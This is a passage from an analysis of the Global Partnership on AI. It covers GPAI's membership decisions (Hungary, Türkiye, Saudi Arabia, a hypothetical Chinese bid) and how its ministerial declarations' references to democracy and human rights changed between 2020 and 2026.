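Singapore and India were founding members of GPAI, so existing members never had to decide whether to admit them. Singapore holds regular elections, but the same party has governed since before independence in 1965. Its inclusion shows that the founders cared about AI competence and good relations as well as the form of government.

India is harder to classify. V-Dem still rated it an electoral democracy in the report available when GPAI launched, but downgraded it to an electoral autocracy in March 2021. The Indian government rejects such ratings. The founders could fairly say they had admitted a democracy, and India's size made it valuable to any coalition meant to offset China. Still, the founders had a procedure for reviewing members whose conduct no longer matched the shared values, and India later became chair.

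The merger let Hungary bypass the shared values test and join because it belonged to the OECD. By 2024, V-Dem had classed the country as an electoral autocracy for years, and it still did at the end of 2025, as bne IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates* reports. Excluding Hungary was never realistic, because a joint body with the OECD would have been turning away one of the OECD's own members.

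Türkiye did apply, and the Ministerial Council approved its application by consensus, according to the Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding Türkiye’s Membership to GPAI* (2022), so no member insisted on a vote. The ministry based its case on Türkiye's standing as a founding member of the OECD, a NATO ally and a G20 member with a growing AI industry. It promised ethical and responsible use of AI but made no claim about democracy. Türkiye's admission is better evidence than Hungary's that the members did not use the democracy indices as a barrier, because they approved an application from a country that scored poorly on each index.

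Saudi Arabia is the hardest case, since it is an absolute monarchy without national elections. GPAI (2026) announced the country's admission in the co-chairs' summary of a Council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February. In the summary, GPAI presents the two new members as a sign of its growing influence and says that expansion "on the basis of shared values" remains an important objective because it brings diverse national and regional perspectives into a common approach. This argument for having more members would apply to almost any country in the region. GPAI does not explain in the summary how Saudi Arabia had shown a record of responsible AI grounded in human rights.

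Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) reported that Saudi officials expected membership to let the country help shape international AI standards and attract more foreign investment. Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of the Saudi data and AI authority, said that Saudi Arabia was the first Arab member and ranked third in the world for contributions to the OECD's database of AI policies, with more than 60 (Zawya, *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership*, 2026). That figure is relevant to the requirement that a member be proactive, but it doesn't show whether the policies protect anyone's rights.

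Under the consensus rule, any existing member, including the United States, could have vetoed Saudi Arabia's application, but none did. A government with doubts may have decided that blocking it was not worth the strain on diplomatic relations. Washington's acceptance fits its move away from coalitions based on shared values, already evident in Pax Silica.

### What would happen to a Chinese application?

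If China had applied in early 2023, when the 2022 rules were in force and GPAI had 29 members, it would have been eligible as a country. Because it was not an Adherent, it would have had to endorse Annex A, including the recommendations to governments, which was a slightly greater commitment than it had made at the G20. Nothing prevented it from doing so. Up to this point, the outcome would have depended only on the text of the rules.

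China would have easily met any reasonable standard of AI expertise, and it could have pointed to its active role in international discussions of AI. The Executive Council would have had to judge whether that role was "grounded in human rights" and how much weight to give China's very low scores for democracy and its use of surveillance. Most members would probably have found against China, and they could have honestly cited the shared values test.

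But the final decision was political, and the rules were weaker than Kratsios's assurance implied. Once any member objected, China would have needed two-thirds of the votes, or 20 if all 29 members took part, so ten members could have blocked it. The United States could not have done so alone. The G7 countries and the European Union together had only eight votes, though they would almost certainly have found two more.

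Under the present rules, China would first have to adhere to the OECD Recommendation, since its G20 endorsement would not count. It would then contact the secretariat, which might or might not send it an application form. The dues would be trivial, and China has plenty of experts to nominate. Whether it met the human rights condition would again be a matter of judgement. In the Plenary, however, any one country could block its admission by objecting, without having to persuade anyone that China had failed to meet that condition.

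So the merger let the United States enforce Kratsios's prediction by itself. It also made the shared values test less important in practice, because a member with a veto can reject an applicant for any reason. Saudi Arabia was admitted, although V-Dem classifies both it and China as closed autocracies. A member that accepted Saudi Arabia therefore could not consistently reject China for its form of government alone. It could still cite China's use of AI, including the surveillance systems Chinese companies export, or China's status as a strategic rival.

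### A narrow club or a wide one?

The best argument for a narrow club is that any member can obstruct its work. The Plenary approves reports and the work programme by consensus, and all members take part on an equal footing. A government that relies on surveillance can therefore hold up a paper on the dangers of surveillance or insist on softer wording. It can also block future applicants. Governments can do this without bad faith, since they routinely defend their own practices, and the risk increases with each member that has such practices to defend.

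Membership also improves a country's reputation, but only if some countries are not members. Saudi Arabia expects GPAI membership to make it more attractive to investors. If investors treat membership as a mark of responsible AI, the existing members are lending their credibility to a government whose conduct they do not control. Members could set a stricter standard and ask for changes before admitting a country, but this works only if the applicant wants to join enough to make them.

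Supporters of wider membership can reply that GPAI produces research and practical tools, not treaties or export controls, so members have little to lose by sharing them. The 2022 Terms of Reference rightly made the Executive Council responsible for seeking out prospective members from under-represented regions. Senegal is still the only African member, and other African countries now have an alternative in China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Ethiopia is a founding member of that organization, and its government presented membership as proof of its commitment to international cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026).

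This is a strong case for admitting more countries like Senegal, which V-Dem rates as a democracy and which had few other ways to join such discussions, but a weaker one for admitting Saudi Arabia, a rich country with many international partners. Under the 2024 concept note, non-members can attend the Plenary as observers, and the Council can invite them to discuss particular subjects at ministerial level. GPAI's members could have worked with Saudi Arabia in this way, and heard its regional perspective, without giving it a veto over their reports and new members.

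## What the ministers' declarations say about democracy

Governments issued seven joint texts about GPAI between May 2020 and February 2026. None of them names China or refers to authoritarian states. The first six mention democracy or democratic values, while the latest mentions neither democracy nor human rights.

The table counts uses of "democracy" or "democratic", and of "human rights". For the G7 declaration, it covers only the paragraph on GPAI.

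| Text | Chair or host | Democracy | Human rights | China or authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 declaration, May 2020 | United States | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Founders' statement, June 2020 | None named | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Tokyo declaration, November 2022 | Japan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi declaration, December 2023 | India | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| New Delhi declaration, July 2024 | India | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Belgrade declaration, December 2024 | Serbia, with Slovakia | 2 | 2 | 0 |
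| Co-chairs' summary, February 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are small, and the texts vary in length from two sentences in the G7 paragraph to 19 clauses in the July 2024 text, so how ministers used the words matters more than how often they used them.

### The wording from 2020 to 2024

In their declaration of May 2020, the G7 science ministers wrote that GPAI would advance AI "that reflects our shared democratic values". They also committed to developing and using AI in line with human rights, fundamental freedoms and those values. GPAI's founding members repeated this commitment in their joint statement less than three weeks later, but added "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI".

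That addition makes "our shared democratic values" more modest, because the Recommendation's values mainly concern the conduct of AI operators, and China had accepted them at the G20. Without the addition, the phrase could mean the values of democratic countries. When the founders described GPAI's purpose, they used the older Canadian and French formula, which includes human rights and economic growth but not democracy.

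GPAI's ministers issued no declaration for more than two years after the partnership's launch. *Results of GPAI Summit 2022*, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2022), describes the Tokyo declaration as the first. In it, ministers affirmed their commitment to "protecting and promoting human-centred values and democracy" (GPAI, 2022). This is the strongest commitment to democracy in any of the seven texts, because protecting democracy itself goes further than using AI in line with democratic values. But the ministers did not mention human rights, and three clauses later they welcomed Serbia and Türkiye, both of which V-Dem rated as autocracies that year.

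Ministers issued the next declaration, GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), in New Delhi on 13 December 2023, when India was taking over the chair from Japan. They described their commitment to the OECD principles as "rooted in democratic values and human rights", and listed threats to both among the risks of advanced AI, alongside disinformation and unemployment. GPAI itself still wrote no rules, but ministers promised to advance trustworthy AI within their own jurisdictions, including, "as appropriate", by developing regulations, which would have troubled Kratsios in 2020.

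Ministers met again in New Delhi on 3 July 2024 (Press Information Bureau, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024*, 2024). Their declaration mentions democratic values and human rights only in a list of things that AI might endanger (GPAI, 2024). The ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD Recommendation and to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which China had also accepted. Most of the declaration concerns the merger with the OECD, which left little room for a statement of values.

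Five months later, in Belgrade, ministers gave their fullest list of shared values. They began their declaration by reaffirming democracy, human rights, the rule of law and individual liberty (GPAI, 2024). The wording closely resembles how OECD members describe their own organization, so it probably came with the merger.

GPAI's (2025) summary record of the Belgrade meeting shows how members negotiated. When someone suggested citing UNESCO's Recommendation, the chair, Serbian science minister Jelena Begović, answered that members were "not fully aligned" on it, and the reference, which ministers had accepted in July, stayed out of the text. One delegation submitted a written note on how it understood the word "gender". The record contains no objection to the language on democracy or human rights, although Hungary, India, Singapore and Türkiye took part.

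Another delegation, probably the European Union, supported the text but needed more time for internal approval. On 18 December, the Council of the European Union asked EU governments to approve the declaration, which it classed as a non-binding instrument (*Written procedure to approve the Ministerial Declaration*, 2024). The Council's *End of written procedure* (2024) records that all of them had voted in favor by the next day. Begović had said that the declaration would count as adopted once every delegation had finished its approvals. GPAI's most explicit statement on democracy was therefore adopted about a month before Donald Trump returned to office.

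The EU's classification almost certainly applies to GPAI's other declarations too, since they are also statements of political intent without any means of enforcement.

### The Tokyo clause on unlawful and irresponsible use

The ministers come closest to identifying an opponent in the fourth clause of the Tokyo declaration, where they "oppose unlawful and irresponsible use of artificial intelligence and other technologies", which they describe as out of line with their shared values.

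The Japanese ministry's fuller briefing, *GPAIサミット2022について* (2022) ("On the GPAI Summit 2022"), attributes the declaration to Japan's initiative as chair. It lists the clause among the main points of agreement but gives no reason for it and names no target.

The date suggests that the ministers had Russia in mind. They met nine months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the preceding clause refers to a "peaceful society". The words "and other technologies" also extend the objection beyond AI. Five months later, Japan chaired a meeting of G7 digital ministers, who condemned government restrictions on networks. Asia News Network (2023) read this as aimed at countries such as China and Russia. Japan was evidently willing to lead such criticism within the G7, but the G7 is a different group and its ministers used different words, so their statement does not establish what the Tokyo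 clause meant.

The clause was badly drafted if it was meant to criticize Chinese surveillance. Read literally, it covers use that is both unlawful and irresponsible, and a government's surveillance is often lawful under its own statutes. Unless ministers had international law in mind, the clause applies more readily to criminals than to states. This vagueness may have helped members with very different political systems accept it. No later ministerial declaration repeats the clause, and the nearest equivalent is "potential malicious uses", one of the risks listed in July 2024.

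### The summary of February 2026

Ministers at Belgrade promised to meet again in Bratislava, at the end of 2025 according to the record. The next published Council text instead came from a meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, held alongside the India AI Impact Summit. Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea co-chaired the meeting and issued a "summary statement".

Ministers issue a declaration in their own name, and every delegation has to accept the wording. The 2026 text is a chairs' summary, which is the chairs' own account of what ministers "underscored", "commended" and "welcomed" at the meeting. Under the merger terms of June 2024, GPAI expected its Council to adopt a statement or declaration each year, but the 2026 text includes no statement that the Council adopted it.

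GPAI's co-chairs kept some of the earlier language. They described the partnership's mission as promoting human-centric, safe and trustworthy AI "grounded in the OECD AI Principles", and said that membership should expand on the basis of "shared values", but did not say what those values were. They also did not mention liberty or the rule of law, which ministers had affirmed in Belgrade.

Despite the omission, the co-chairs' summary still refers to documents that mention democratic values and human rights. It praises GPAI's work as "guided by" the Belgrade declaration, and the OECD AI Principles still include both terms. A government that accepts the summary therefore accepts those references. But almost any government can endorse unnamed "shared values", and the same summary welcomes Saudi Arabia as a member.

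Most of the summary is about practical projects, including live data on computing capacity and AI investment, analysis of AI agents, and a policy toolkit that GPAI would develop with non-member countries. Ministers also wanted more participation in the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative with a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

GPAI does not appear to have published another Council text since then. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists only the four declarations from Tokyo to Belgrade. The partnership is still active, and the OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance* announces a meeting on 8 December 2026 about how to test and certify AI systems.

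### What the United States was willing to sign

All four ministerial declarations date from Joe Biden's presidency, when the United States readily joined international statements on AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and, in 2024, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and a United Nations resolution led by the United States. The United States also joined the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement (2024), together with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Biden administration thus supported democratic language in GPAI while signing other texts with undemocratic governments.

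This changed within weeks of Trump's return, when the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, 61 countries signed, including China and democracies such as Canada, India and Japan. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and neglected national security. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

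In 2020 Kratsios cited China's conduct as a reason to join an international body. By July 2025, the administration was treating Chinese influence as a reason to distrust such bodies. Its AI Action Plan, published that month, criticized international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and for being open to Chinese influence, CSIS reports. The plan also called for countering that influence within international bodies.

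Kratsios, who had returned to the White House to direct its science and technology office, took a harder line than the plan. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, he rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS, the United States was alone in opposing the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, and Kratsios's remarks indicated a wish to minimize the role of international bodies.

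Michael Kratsios again rejected global AI governance in New Delhi in February 2026. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he urged other countries to build "sovereign" AI on American technology. He also recalled Vance's attempt in Paris to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In a bilateral declaration that week, the United States and India promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, describes the American position as a shift from diplomatic engagement to industrial policy and commercial partnerships.

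But Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the United States signed the summit's joint text, the Delhi Declaration, as did China and every other G7 country. Kratsios objected to international control, but Brookings notes that he called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one.

It is unclear whether the United States took part in the GPAI Council meeting at the same summit. OECD (2026) describes the meeting as closed to the public and does not list the participants. The Belgrade record, by contrast, names Stephan Lang as head of the American delegation. Senior American officials were in New Delhi, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists Kratsios, two under secretaries and an ambassador. The Asia Business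 Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Chairs GPAI Ministerial Council Meeting in India* (2026) reports that Bae met Kratsios separately to discuss a Korean-American technology agreement, but it does not report that Kratsios attended the Council meeting.

### Why the wording changed

The host's influence is the best-documented cause of change in the declarations. Japan initiated the Tokyo declaration. In the December 2023 declaration, ministers explicitly supported India's plan for more equal access to computing power and data, and made agriculture a new priority. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an Indian minister of state, presented that declaration as a way to spread AI's benefits to the Global South, Outlook India (2023) reported. He said the members had adopted it unanimously after a four-and-a-half-hour meeting.

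Despite India's emphasis on development, the December 2023 declaration mentions democracy and human rights as often as the Belgrade one. A host's preferences would matter more in 2026, when the co-chairs wrote a summary that placed the discussions "in the spirit of" India's summit. Singapore, which V-Dem does not rate as a democracy, might have preferred not to mention democracy, but it had accepted "shared democratic values" in 2020, and its fellow co-chair was a democracy.

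The order of events suggests that admitting more autocracies did not steadily weaken the declarations' democratic language. Ministers agreed on the Belgrade declaration after GPAI's largest expansion, with Serbia in the chair, and it has the fullest list of democratic values. Saudi Arabia's admission may have weakened the language, because it would have been awkward for the co-chairs to welcome an absolute monarchy and celebrate the members' shared democracy in the same paragraph. The only evidence for this is the timing.

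If the Belgrade wording did come from the OECD, the merger probably strengthened the language on democracy. The merger does not explain the change in 2026, because the OECD was already GPAI's partner when ministers met in Belgrade.

The change in American policy between Belgrade and New Delhi could explain the lack of a new declaration. GPAI works by consensus, and chairs often issue a summary to avoid negotiating a text that one government might block. But the United States signed the Delhi Declaration at the same summit, and no published record shows that it blocked a GPAI declaration.

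American opposition is a weaker explanation for the missing references to democracy and human rights. The administration's complaints were about regulation, bureaucracy and "cultural agendas", and Trump's first administration had chaired the meeting that put "shared democratic values" into the G7 text twice. Some American officials may have disliked the human rights language, but there is no evidence that they asked for its removal. More likely, the co-chairs wanted a short, practical summary that no member would dispute, and did not think the references were worth the risk of an argument.
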